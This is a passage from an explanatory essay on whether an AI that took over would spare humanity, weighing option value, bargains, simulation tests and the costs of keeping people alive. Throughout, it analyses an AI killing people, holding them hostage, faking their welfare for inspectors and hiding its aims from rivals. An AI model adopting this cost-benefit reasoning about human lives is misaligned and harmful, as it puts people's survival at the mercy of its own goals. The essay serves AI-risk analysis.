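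The calculation also assumes that upkeep falls in proportion to the number of people. On Earth it might hardly fall at all, because ten million people need the same climate and breathable air as eight billion. In that case, an AI that left the survivors on the planet would save little by killing the rest. It would save far more by moving the ten million into a sealed habitat and using Earth for something else.

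## Might humans be worth keeping as something to bargain with?

An AI that wanted to study people might be satisfied with brain scans and a small colony, but another power that cared about people might not be. If the AI could sell humanity's safety to such a power, it would have a use for living humans even if it had no use for them itself. This counts as option value only until a buyer makes an offer, because after that the AI would be considering an actual trade rather than a possible one.

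A buyer might also take over the upkeep. In the earlier example, suppose there is a one in ten chance that after a century a buyer will offer something worth 40 and look after the humans from then on. Sparing everyone is then worth 0.1 × 40 − 1, or 3, instead of 2. If the buyer would pay a share *s* of that price for brain scans, killing everyone and storing the scans is worth 4*s*, so the AI does better by keeping people alive only if *s* is below three quarters.

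The number of people kept alive matters more to a buyer than to a researcher. A researcher searching for a rare trait gains almost nothing from the last of eight billion people, but a buyer who wants each person to live might offer as much for the last as for the first.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the online discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks a very small payment would be enough to justify keeping humans alive. He guesses that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including honoring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If the gain is a billionth, a one in a thousand chance of an offer worth more than a millionth of the AI's resources would justify sparing people.

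Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with Bostrom, added in the same discussion that when sparing people requires so little, even a weak reason can be enough, such as uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. Soares replied that he had not thought much about these possibilities. He wasn't confident that humanity would be denied a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he cared much more about losing the rest of the universe.

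### Rival AIs on Earth

Several AIs might share power after a takeover. A rival that didn't care about humans would offer nothing in exchange for them. Soares points out that a capable AI could also take humans apart and turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that doesn't require payment. But if one AI out of ten cared slightly about people, it could trade with the other nine so that they leave people a habitable planet.

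Competition might eliminate such a buyer. An AI that uses resources on people has less left for copying itself, so the AIs that end up with most of the power may be the ones that never cared about people. A patient AI could hide its preference and act on it once it had secure agreements with its rivals. That would be too late for living humans if the rivals had already killed them, but the AI might still be able to buy their scans.

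Rival AIs could also make sparing people much less attractive. Christiano thinks conflict among AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' head start hardly changes how much AIs as a group will eventually own, but it can greatly change how much one of them owns, so an AI competing with others might not slow down to spare people.

A rival might still care how an AI treats people, as a sign of how the AI will treat the rival. Turchin suggests that humans might have secretly built a second AI, perhaps in another country, and that it might be watching. It could check on people easily, since it would be on the same planet. Whether it would accept scans in place of living people depends on what it wanted to learn. If it wanted evidence that the AI keeps its promises, scans would not help an AI that had promised to leave people alive.

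### AIs loyal to humans, and hostages

An AI whose goal is to protect people would be the most eager to bargain for them. It might still control some data centres after the takeover, or have escaped into space, or not exist until survivors build it. It might give up nearly everything it had in return for people's safety, or threaten to destroy whatever the misaligned AI wanted if they died. It would know what a healthy human life looks like and would probably insist on seeing people for itself. It would probably also count scanning people without their consent as killing them, though it might trade something to recover the scans.

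The same concern makes people useful as hostages. A misaligned AI could threaten to kill or hurt them unless the loyal AI surrendered. This would keep them alive as long as the loyal AI had something left to give up, but their lives might be much worse than if someone were trading for their welfare.

Whether the misaligned AI is selling something or making a threat depends on what it would have done if nobody else had cared. It is selling something if it wants the Earth for its factories and asks for compensation to leave it alone, but making a threat if it would hurt people only because the loyal AI cares about them. Soares similarly describes a threat as committing to harm another agent, at some loss to yourself, to change its behaviour. He thinks that under good decision theories, agents should ignore threats, because agents that give in will receive more of them.

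Suppose killing everyone would be worth 1 to the misaligned AI. A loyal AI that followed Soares's rule would offer it a little more than 1 to keep people alive and nothing extra to prevent their torture. If the misaligned AI could predict this, it would have no reason to torture anyone. But a loyal AI might not be able to follow the rule with billions of lives at stake, especially if its makers had trained it to give up almost anything to protect people.

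A hostage-taker has to convince the other side that it would carry out its threat, and the simplest way is to harm some of the hostages. Christiano lists this among the ways a takeover could kill many people, since a fairly weak AI might make and carry out threats to get humans to back down. A misaligned AI could also use scans as hostages and copy them as often as it liked. If the loyal AI regarded the running copies as people, the misaligned AI could threaten far more than eight billion of them after everyone on Earth was dead.

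### Alien civilisations

Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model tries to explain why astronomers haven't seen any aliens. It assumes that some civilisations expand very quickly, that they are rare, and that light from them hasn't reached Earth yet. If it is right, an AI from Earth could expect to meet aliens eventually, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The model depends on disputed assumptions, such as that humanity appeared at a typical time for a civilisation. But the bargaining argument only requires the AI to think that aliens might exist.

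David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have taken over the Earth. Even if the AI and the aliens both expanded at almost the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years.

An AI would have to keep a population alive for a long time for a buyer who may never come, and stored scans would need far less upkeep. Soares thinks an AI might well kill everyone and keep scans of their brains in case it met aliens who wanted them. Kind aliens might then buy the scans with paperclips or whatever else the AI valued, and give the scanned people somewhere to live. He thinks this is more likely than any trade with more distant partners, but says the rescue would be due to the aliens' compassion,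 not the AI's decision theory.

Kind buyers may unintentionally encourage an AI to store scans of people instead of keeping them alive. Aliens who found eight billion people in storage would presumably pay to rescue them, even if they thought the AI should have kept them alive. An AI that expects this would expect scans to sell for almost as much as living people, so that *s* is close to 1. The aliens could protect living people better if they were known to pay much less for scans, but keeping to that policy would sometimes mean leaving people in storage.

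Even aliens who don't care about humans might also judge the AI by how it treated its makers. An AI that had killed them might seem too ruthless to trust, and others might attack it or refuse to share resources with it. Writers call sparing one's makers for this reason "preserve progenitors". The policy is a clear case of option value, because the AI can't undo the killing and doesn't yet know who is out there or what they will object to.

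But the fewer resources it takes to spare humans, the less sparing them shows about an AI's honesty. An AI that planned to betray its partners could spare humans as easily as an honest one could. More generous treatment would require more resources, but a dishonest AI could provide that too if it expected to gain enough from the deception. Killing humans could still count against an AI, because only AIs that were careless about their reputation would do so. Every AI that cared what others thought would then spare its makers, though the others would learn very little about it from this.

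#### Could they look inside each other instead?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that advanced AIs may not need such indirect evidence. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to understand, or jointly build a third AI that both trust to act for them. An alien that could read the AI's plans wouldn't need to know what had happened to the humans, and the alien might also reveal that it didn't care what had happened to them.

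The reply is that letting a stranger inspect your mind is dangerous. It exposes weaknesses that a stronger AI could exploit, and a more advanced alien might show a mind that looked trustworthy while concealing another. Neither side would know at first which was more advanced, so both might prefer evidence they could check from outside. This seems right for a first meeting, but preserved humans would be useful only until the two sides found a safe method of inspection, such as building the third AI together. The humans' survival would also have to be more convincing than other outside evidence, such as a long record of keeping agreements.

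Aliens would find it hard to check from a distance whether people were well. The AI could control what people said, or alter their brains to make them seem happy. It could also kill everyone and fabricate evidence that they were alive and well. If faking is easy, sensible aliens will ignore the evidence, and then the AI has no reason to keep people well. An honest AI could invite inspectors or leave records that would be hard to forge, but inspectors might be millions of years away. An AI that expects an inspection one day might therefore keep people who would look well to inspectors but are not free.

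The aliens the AI meets might be machines that wiped out their makers. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, most of them may be. Such machines would have no obvious reason to object to the AI having killed humanity, though they might still wonder what it would do to them. Defenders of keeping humans alive answer that the AI can't know in advance whom it will meet, so it should guard against the chance of meeting an AI that still protects its makers. The argument holds only if that chance, multiplied by the harm such an AI could do, outweighs the resources needed to keep humans alive.

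Even aliens who did care about humans might have other priorities. Australia has opposed Japan's whaling for decades, and the two countries are still close partners. Aliens might similarly object to how an AI treats humans but still cooperate with it.

### What different decision theories recommend

An AI's response to these possibilities may depend on how it makes decisions. Suppose sparing humans takes 1 unit of resources, and the AI would gain 100 if an alien AI cooperated with it.

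An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its act would cause. It should spare humans if doing so would raise the chance of cooperation by more than one percentage point, which depends on how likely the aliens are to find out and care. If the aliens could never find out, it should kill the humans.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Sparing humans might be good news even if nobody ever found out, because it would suggest that other AIs with similar histories are merciful too. If this made cooperation three percentage points more likely, sparing humans would be worth 3, and the AI should do it. But the AI might instead conclude that ruthless AIs are the ones that survive, and then killing humans would be the good news. Evidential decision theory alone doesn't determine which inference is right.

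An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as though it were deciding for every agent that uses the same reasoning. If the alien AI also reasons this way, an AI that spares those weaker than itself can expect the alien to do the same. This could protect the AI, since it may turn out to be the weaker of the two. So defenders of "preserve progenitors" think functional decision theory provides the strongest case for it, and causal decision theory the weakest.

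That case depends on exactly what reasoning the two AIs share. A paperclip maker gains only if the reasoning that leads it to spare humans would also lead a stronger AI to spare or reward it, since it gets nothing from aliens sparing their own makers. If both AIs reason that one should cooperate with agents who can retaliate or offer something in return, and take everything from the rest, the paperclip maker can kill humans and still expect good treatment from anyone it can offer something to.

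Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, thinks people often wrongly assume that it makes agents friendly. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that follows the theory will betray a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate whatever the agent does. He thinks people who build a misaligned AI by mistake are like the rock. They release it without being able to tell whether it will repay them, so it gains nothing by repaying them.

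This objection also applies to Turchin's comparison with Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver will take a man stranded in the desert to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Turchin argues that an AI is in the same position, since humans created it and it can now repay them or not. But the driver in the puzzle can tell whether the man will pay. If she picked up everybody, he would have no reason to pay her once he was in town, unless perhaps somebody else was watching.

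Soares accepts that an AI could have reason to cooperate even with a rock if most of the wealth in the universe belonged to agents who punish those who don't. He doubts this, and adds that punishers would have to offer more than the AI would lose. But he was discussing whether an AI would give humans half of everything it could reach, and far fewer punishers would be enough to protect one planet.

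### Whoever might be running a simulation

An AI might also worry that its world is a simulation and that whoever runs it is judging how it treats people. Nelson developed this idea in a series of blog posts in 2007, the last of them *Adam Elga on deterrence*. That post discusses a paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but wasn't entirely comfortable with the conclusion.

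Nelson's version has two inventors, Alice and Bob. Alice would succeed in building a friendly AI, while Bob would try to do the same but accidentally build one whose only goal is to maximise a reward signal. They will toss a coin to decide which of them builds an AI. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will create a copy of Bob's AI, show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won, and switch it off if it mistreats people.

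If Bob wins, his AI can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. In Nelson's example, the AI values taking over and ignoring people's interests at 1 in the real world and 0 in the simulation, and it values taking over but leaving people mostly free at 0.999 in either. So it should leave them mostly free if it thinks there is more than a one in a thousand chance that it is in a simulation. Bob's AI, a theoretical design called AIXI, halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. Ten extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of about a thousand, so Alice's plan works if the simulation takes fewer than about ten more bits to describe than the real world does.

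A critic objected that an AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the world. But this would help only if it made Alice less likely to carry them out. If her AI punished the copy anyway, the modified AI would still get 1 in the real world and 0 in the simulation, so it would do better than 0.999 only if the chance of being in a simulation was below one in a thousand, as before.

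Nelson admitted that no human would accept the argument and thought the plan would probably fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering the argument, or its makers might have programmed it to assume its world is real. His later post *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) adds that people might not bother to run the simulations, that other simulation arguments might matter more to the AI, and that the AI might have a policy of ignoring or retaliating against coercion.

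Turchin wants future friendly AIs to run many such tests. He estimates a 50% chance that an AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is about violence towards its makers. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. Since he thinks that treating people well would use less than a millionth of the AI's resources, he concludes that the AI would gain at least 5,000 times what it used. This assumes that an AI has as much to lose in a simulation as in reality. If it only cares about the real world, being switched off in a simulation may be no loss.

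Donald Hobson objected to an early draft that if nothing an AI does in a simulation affects the real world, it should act as though its world is real, because its choices matter only in that case. Turchin replies that real aliens or a hidden rival might be watching, and that developers might test an AI in a simulation before releasing it, so an AI that failed the test would lose its chance to act in the real world. Developers could run such a test, but not if the AI had already escaped and taken over.

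#### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi avoids Hobson's objection by offering a reward in the real world. He imagines that humanity eventually builds an AI that shares its goals, and that some people then use a small part of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. These simulations would be good enough to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over.

When a misaligned AI takes over one of the simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it has to stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs, leave people unharmed, and alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it passes, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe, and if it fails, it gets at most a server to run on. They can see everything that happens, so the AI can't fake people's welfare.

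Matolcsi would still give the AI two planets if it killed everyone but ran their scans in a virtual world, provided his advisers were sure the copies had similar experiences. An AI that values planets equally and would otherwise use the Earth itself faces roughly the following choice.

| What the AI does | Planets gained if its world is real | Planets gained if it is in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 1 | 0 |
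| Kills everyone and runs their scans | 1 | 2 |
| Spares everyone | 0 | 10 |

If the chance of being in a test is *q*, the AI does better by sparing everyone than by killing everyone when 10*q* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* is more than 1 in 11. Killing people and running their scans is worth 1 + *q*, so sparing everyone is the best of the three options only if *q* is more than 1 in 9. Below that, the AI does best by running the scans, if doing so takes negligible resources. Matolcsi could lower both thresholds by offering more planets, and he says he would also compensate an AI that lost distant galaxies because sparing people had delayed it.

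An AI with a limited goal, such as its own survival, might agree to much more. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an AI that served humanity. He would give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared people, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily.

This offer gives an AI a reason to spare people, but that reason isn't option value. The AI must commit to sparing them before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real, and it would fail the test if it spared them for now but kept the freedom to kill them later. The offer would protect people more reliably than option value does, because an AI that accepted it would give up the option to kill them.

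### Would anyone pay for humans in particular?

Soares doubts that the outside buyers Redwood Research has in mind, including some the AI could never meet, would have enough to spend or would spend it on humans.

Some of the buyers might be humans in other branches of the universe where, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, alignment succeeded. Soares thinks success or failure may be so heavily determined by now that very few branches with the same people turn out differently. If changing the outcome would take as much quantum luck as calling 75 coin tosses in a row, the successful branches would have only about one 38-billion-trillionth of the weight of the failed ones, and the humans in them couldn't buy a single star for the humans in the failed branches, even with everything they owned.

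Matolcsi replies that the branches could have separated much earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes, adds an argument based on Soares's career. If Soares's work reduces the chance of takeover by even one in ten billion, and a single quantum event decades ago affected whether he was born, then one such event can change the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵.

Soares agrees that 75 tosses would very likely be enough if they happened fifty years ago. But he points out that people in branches that separated that long ago would have a vast number of doomed populations to choose from and no special attachment to this one. People in branches that separated more recently would care more, but there would be far fewer of them. Matolcsi also argues that people who decide now to pay make it more likely that their counterparts elsewhere will do the same. Soares thinks that if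 distant strangers did the rescuing, people here who took credit for it would be like a child taking credit for a firefighter's work.

Anyone who could reward an AI for sparing humans could also reward it for something else. Soares asks why simulators would choose humans over, for example, giant gold obelisks. A misaligned AI in another branch might also offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if this one turned a planet into staples. Matolcsi replies that some people would give much more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas an AI that valued all planets equally wouldn't give more than one planet for another. An AI that wants staples has no reason to want the Earth in particular when any similar planet would do.

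Greenblatt guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources and often cares about avoiding extermination. He thinks even a share of one in a thousand would easily be enough to prevent the worst killing. He suggests that a hundred-millionth of humanity's expected resources would probably be enough for Earth. But nobody knows how much of the universe is controlled by beings that would want to help.

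Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem. After winning, a misaligned AI could run its own simulations, in which young AIs gain nothing by sparing people. If humanity succeeds in only one case out of a hundred, each misaligned AI needs to run only about a hundredth as many simulations as a successful humanity would for the totals to match. He expects humanity to get a share in proportion to its chance of winning, as in any other bargain. That share might give people an hour, a year or a billion years. Matolcsi agrees that an AI with a good decision theory would respond to how much it is offered and not to the number of simulations, but he thinks the first AI to take over might not reason so well.

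The AI also has to believe that the buyers will pay. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, advises people to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later, because such trade could be dangerous. Wei Dai, who proposed an early relative of functional decision theory, doubts that people today can make a binding promise. He compares them to a child who vows to spend all their adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answers that an adult might well honour a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their wealth that way. Another participant in the discussion argues that a young AI would put the chance of payment at one half and should still accept. That would reduce the ten planets in the table to an expected five, so sparing everyone would be better than killing everyone only if *q* was more than 1 in 6.

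Supporters compare the scheme to insurance. A civilisation that doesn't yet know whether it will succeed has a reason to agree that the winners will rescue the losers. Critics compare a reckless civilisation to a lifelong smoker who wants to join a cancer insurance pool, since civilisations that are careful with AI would have little reason to insure it. The reckless civilisation could offer more in return, but only in the branches where it succeeded.

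The AI doesn't have to settle any of this when it takes over. It could leave people alive until it had enough computing power to run its own simulations of possible buyers, then kill the people if it found no buyers. Option value supports this plan, although an AI that followed it would fail Matolcsi's test. Waiting would require the AI to tolerate people only during its early growth, but that may be when they are most in its way.

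## What does keeping humans alive cost the AI?

Keeping humans alive uses matter and energy, slows the AI's expansion, requires it to guard them, and may let a rival gain ground. Most published estimates put the burden at a billionth of the AI's eventual resources or less, but they mainly measure the effect of slower expansion. The risk that people build a rival could be larger than all the other burdens combined.

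### Matter and energy

By Turchin's estimates, housing everyone in space would use less than one part in 100 billion of the solid material within easy reach in the inner Solar System. The International Space Station weighs about 300 tonnes and supports six people, and he assumes that an AI could manage with ten tonnes per person. Eight billion people would then need 80 billion tonnes, which he rounds up to 100 billion. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and he counts it as half of the material within easy reach.

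Almost all of the 80 billion tonnes is habitat. At an average of 50 kilograms, eight billion human bodies weigh 400 million tonnes, or 0.5% of the total. Turchin thinks a young AI might still want the bodies, because they contain carbon that it could burn or build tiny machines from. But he argues that such an AI is much more likely to kill people to stop them from switching it off than to use their atoms, because being switched off would be about a billion times worse for it than going without those atoms.

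Leaving humans the Earth would take far more resources than moving them to space habitats. Turchin calls it the most resource-intensive option, because the Earth weighs almost as much as all the other rocky planets together. He writes that the planet is doomed if the AI is in a rush to surround the Sun with collectors. But he adds that the AI has a reason to look elsewhere for material first, because the Earth's gravity is harder to overcome than an asteroid's.

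The Earth would also need its sunlight. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the institute that Soares leads, Yudkowsky asks what an AI that had enclosed the Sun would lose by leaving a hole for the Earth. The Earth is a disc of radius *R* at a distance *d* from the Sun, so it catches

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*²

of the light. With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion, that is one part in 2.2 billion. Human bodies need much less. Each runs on about 100 watts, so all of them together run on 800 billion watts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth is more than 200,000 times that.

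Yudkowsky uses these numbers to argue that people would die. One part in 2.2 billion of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Likewise, Yudkowsky argues, an AI with no use for people won't leave a hole in its shell around the Sun to let light reach Earth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the size of the Solar System will keep humanity safe. It doesn't refute the option value argument, but low upkeep protects people only if the AI thinks it might have a use for them.

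People probably couldn't earn their upkeep by working. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs for buns saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26, and the less productive country five hours out of 50. But this assumes that both countries go on existing. The more productive country might gain more by taking the other's land, and an AI would gain more by taking the sunlight people use if it could make more with it than they could. Similarly, the possibility of trade didn't keep horses from being slaughtered for glue once their work was worth less than their hay.

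### Delay

For an AI that wants to settle other galaxies, time matters more than material, because the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach every year. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), something that left today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses about

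3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 in 5.5 billion

of everything within reach. Ord rounds this to one in five billion, and puts the loss at about three galaxies a year out of roughly 20 billion. Slower ships would reach fewer galaxies, but a year's delay would lose nearly the same share of them at any speed above 2% of the speed of light. The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model predicts. Ord warns that the model is not settled, and that the limits may be different if it is wrong.

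This rate can be used to convert an estimated delay into an estimated loss of resources. Christiano guesses that the AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone, mainly because he guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by something closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's 2025 notes, Ryan Greenblatt expects that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Keeping people only as uploads, scans that run as working minds, might take a trillionth.

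| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Estimates it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | Greenblatt's figure for uploads; the bottom of Christiano's range |
| 1 month | 1 in 66 billion | Greenblatt's probable limit for keeping people physically alive |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | His probable limit for also leaving the Earth intact |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.8 billion | His outer limit for leaving the Earth intact |
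| 5.5 years | 1 in a billion | The top of Christiano's range |

The published shares fit the published delays, but the delays are guesses about an industry that doesn't exist. Greenblatt explains that the AI could keep the delay short by building at full speed until it had enough factories to make shelters, pausing any work that would kill people while it moved them in, and then continuing. Leaving the Earth intact would delay the AI longer because it would have to do more of its early building in space.

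Scanning people would cause a delay too, because the AI would still have to round them up before its industry killed them. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would take between one and a thousand times the resources of making uploads. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, scanning saves the AI very little, and the case for replacing living people with scans is weaker than it looks if you count only the upkeep of stored scans.

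Soares argues that the AI would gain time by burning the biosphere. Recalling an old calculation from memory, he says that burning a square metre of it releases about as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in ten days. But if burning it let the AI leave ten days earlier, the AI would gain only about one part in 200 billion of the reachable galaxies, a smaller share than for Greenblatt's month.

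Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that humanity should focus on the relative loss when planning its own expansion, and that this loss is too slow to justify a rush. Whether an AI would agree depends on its goals. A participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes objects that even one galaxy is an enormous thing to give up. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a universe with humans in it might similarly choose the extra galaxy every time. Greenblatt replies that by a small motive he means a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. He thinks people have many such motives, and that an AI might as well.

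The option-value argument can't rely on that reply, because it is meant to apply to an AI that only wants more of something else. A month's delay loses such an AI about a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars. It should accept the delay only if the chance of needing people, multiplied by what they would be worth, exceeds that loss. Satisfying its curiosity about dreams wouldn't be enough, but a use that affected its whole future could be. In the earlier example of the repair crew, people improved the AI's chance of surviving a century by 1 in 50,000, while a century's delay would lose only about 1 in 55 million of the reachable galaxies.

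### Guards

Soares's other reason for the AI to kill people is that they might build a second superintelligence. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that taking people apart sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that could detect and stop every attempt while people tried to subvert it. He asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

Carl Shulman replies that guards would take few resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and they could also run the habitat and its machinery. It would only have to make more copies of the software and robots it already used elsewhere. Shulman thinks the guards would use little power compared with the people's bodies. Even if they used ten times as much as those bodies, they would need 8 trillion watts, which is less than the 12 trillion that Ord says humanity controls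 today and about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output.

This seems to answer the claim that guarding would take too many resources, but it doesn't settle how often the guards would fail. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. But a one in a billion chance of losing everything is as bad, on average, as a delay of five and a half years. Guards that use almost no energy could still leave the AI with a risk that outweighs all the other resources it uses to keep humans alive.

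The size of that risk would depend mostly on how far ahead the AI is. One commenter on Soares's essay argues that humans couldn't build a competitive superintelligence without the help of one, and that the AI should worry more about whether the successors it builds will share its goals. Another points out that the AI could just wreck human technology, since eight billion people without computers or factories won't build anything dangerous soon. But most of them depend on global supply chains for food, so this might kill nearly everyone anyway. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that a mature AI could contain any danger from humanity with a fraction of the resources it set aside for humanity anyway, but treats the period before the AI has an overwhelming advantage as the most dangerous.

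During that period, killing people might also be the riskier choice. Turchin argues that any attempt to organise mass killing would provoke resistance and make people more likely to switch the AI off. He advises the AI to make itself indestructible instead, for example by building its own infrastructure that no human weapon could damage. Such an AI would have much less to fear from people, but Christiano notes that a weaker one might find it hard to be safe from humans without killing them.

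### What the AI can't get back

Waiting isn't fully reversible either. The AI can't recover the galaxies it loses through delay, or any part of the universe that a rival AI built by humans takes and holds.

All of these losses can be measured as shares of what the AI would otherwise have. Let *V* be what people would be worth to it if it needed them, *p* the chance that it will, *d* the loss from delay, *g* the resources used for guarding, *r* the chance that people build a rival, and *D* the share the rival would take. Leaving out any upkeep after the AI has learned whether it needs people, it should spare them if

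*pV* > *d* + *g* + *rD*.

Suppose people would be worth 20,000 galaxies, or a millionth of everything the AI could reach, if it turned out to need them, and that sparing them takes a month's delay and almost no guarding. If no rival were possible, the AI should spare them if the chance of needing them were more than 1 in 66,000. With the same delay, a one in a billion chance of a rival that would take half of everything would raise that threshold to about 1 in 1,900, and a one in a million chance would raise it to 1 in 2.

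Two corrections lower *r*, which favours sparing people. First, *r* should include only the rival projects that the AI fails to stop, since guards can shut down those they discover in time. Second, killing people has its own risks, so *r* should be the risk of sparing them minus the risk of trying to kill them. If the AI expected a dangerous fight, *r* could even be negative, and fear of a rival would then be a reason to leave people alone for the moment.

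A rival built on Earth is also most dangerous early on. Once the AI has sent ships in every direction at nearly the speed of light, a later rival can't overtake them, although it might seize the Solar System and fight for the galaxies the AI has already settled. If sparing people delays those ships, it prolongs the period in which a rival could take the most.

Delay could also give up territory to rivals that already exist elsewhere. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modelled civilisations that expand as fast as they can until they meet. He found that almost any other expanding civilisation a young one could plausibly detect would limit the young one's expansion to some extent. If both sides travel at the same speed, each year one side delays moves the boundary half a light year towards that side.

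This makes delay more serious if the universe is crowded. Suppose there are aliens in every direction at 100 million light years, Matolcsi's probable minimum distance, and that they set out at the same time as the AI. The AI will then meet them about 50 million light years from Earth, and a year's delay will lose it roughly

3 × (0.5 ÷ 50 million) = 1 in 33 million

of its territory. That is about 165 times the share it would lose in an empty universe. A month's delay would lose 1 in 400 million, which is more than the billionth at the top of Christiano's range. The AI wouldn't know whether such neighbours existed, but it would have to allow for the possibility. The possibility of aliens therefore adds to upkeep as well as supplying a potential buyer for humans.

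### When a small loss is decisive

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI with a small motive to keep people alive might let them die anyway.

In one, the AI is impatient. He means an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. This takes very little impatience. If an AI values everything 0.0012% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay already loses it one part in a million, 66,000 times as much as Ord's rate implies. That AI would still care half as much about events 58,000 years away as about events today, which is far more patience than any human shows. An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year would lose about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay.

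An impatient AI wouldn't care much about distant galaxies, most of which it couldn't reach for billions of years. It would care about what it could soon do with the Earth and the Sun, and people would be in the way. But Greenblatt argues that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since much of what they want might lose its value before they finished taking over, and that they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans instead.

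Several AIs might also be in a race that they can't agree to slow down, which Christiano considers the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Suppose two equal AIs have industries that double in size every month. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. Even a two-day pause would reduce its share by more than one percentage point, which is over ten billion times the trillionth lost to the expansion of the universe in those two days.

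The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to pause, because then none would fall behind, but they would need to trust each other or have some way to check. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects that Christiano disagrees because Christiano thinks it would be harder for a single AI to gain a decisive lead. If Soares is right about that, keeping humans alive should take close to the tiny shares in the table, and an AI that killed everyone would do so because it had no reason to spare them.

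In the remaining situation, the AI never gets round to keeping humans alive. People and organisations rarely carry out small priorities that are unrelated to their other work, even when these take little effort, because deciding to do so takes attention. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would behave like this. The danger seems greater if the AI's reason for sparing people is option value rather than affection, because it would have to work out that people might be useful before its factories had made the question irrelevant. It could also decide wrongly because it misjudged a possibility that it thought remote.

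### How many people would survive a takeover?

Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research are a 25% chance of extinction and 50% of people dead on average. They combine three ways a takeover could kill people.

The largest risk is from industry. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, for the reasons just given. Together these give about a 70% chance that the AI has a small motive and that it is enough. He also gives a 30% chance that the AI has a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources, which lowers the chance that the motive is not enough from 20% to about 15%. He concludes that there is a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

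The AI might also want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

Finally, many people could die in the takeover itself, because killing them would make the takeover easier. If industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. He thinks about 35% of people would die on average in the other 75% of cases, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

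He counts people as dead if the AI scans them against their will and they wouldn't accept this on reflection, or if it alters their minds so much that they are effectively someone else. He counts humanity as extinct only if the takeover kills everyone within 300 years. An AI that kept a few thousand people alive in a shelter would not have caused extinction by this definition.

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, and he has revised his estimates. In the discussion of Soares's essay, he first put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, then later lowered it. After publishing the notes, he said he had become a bit less optimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

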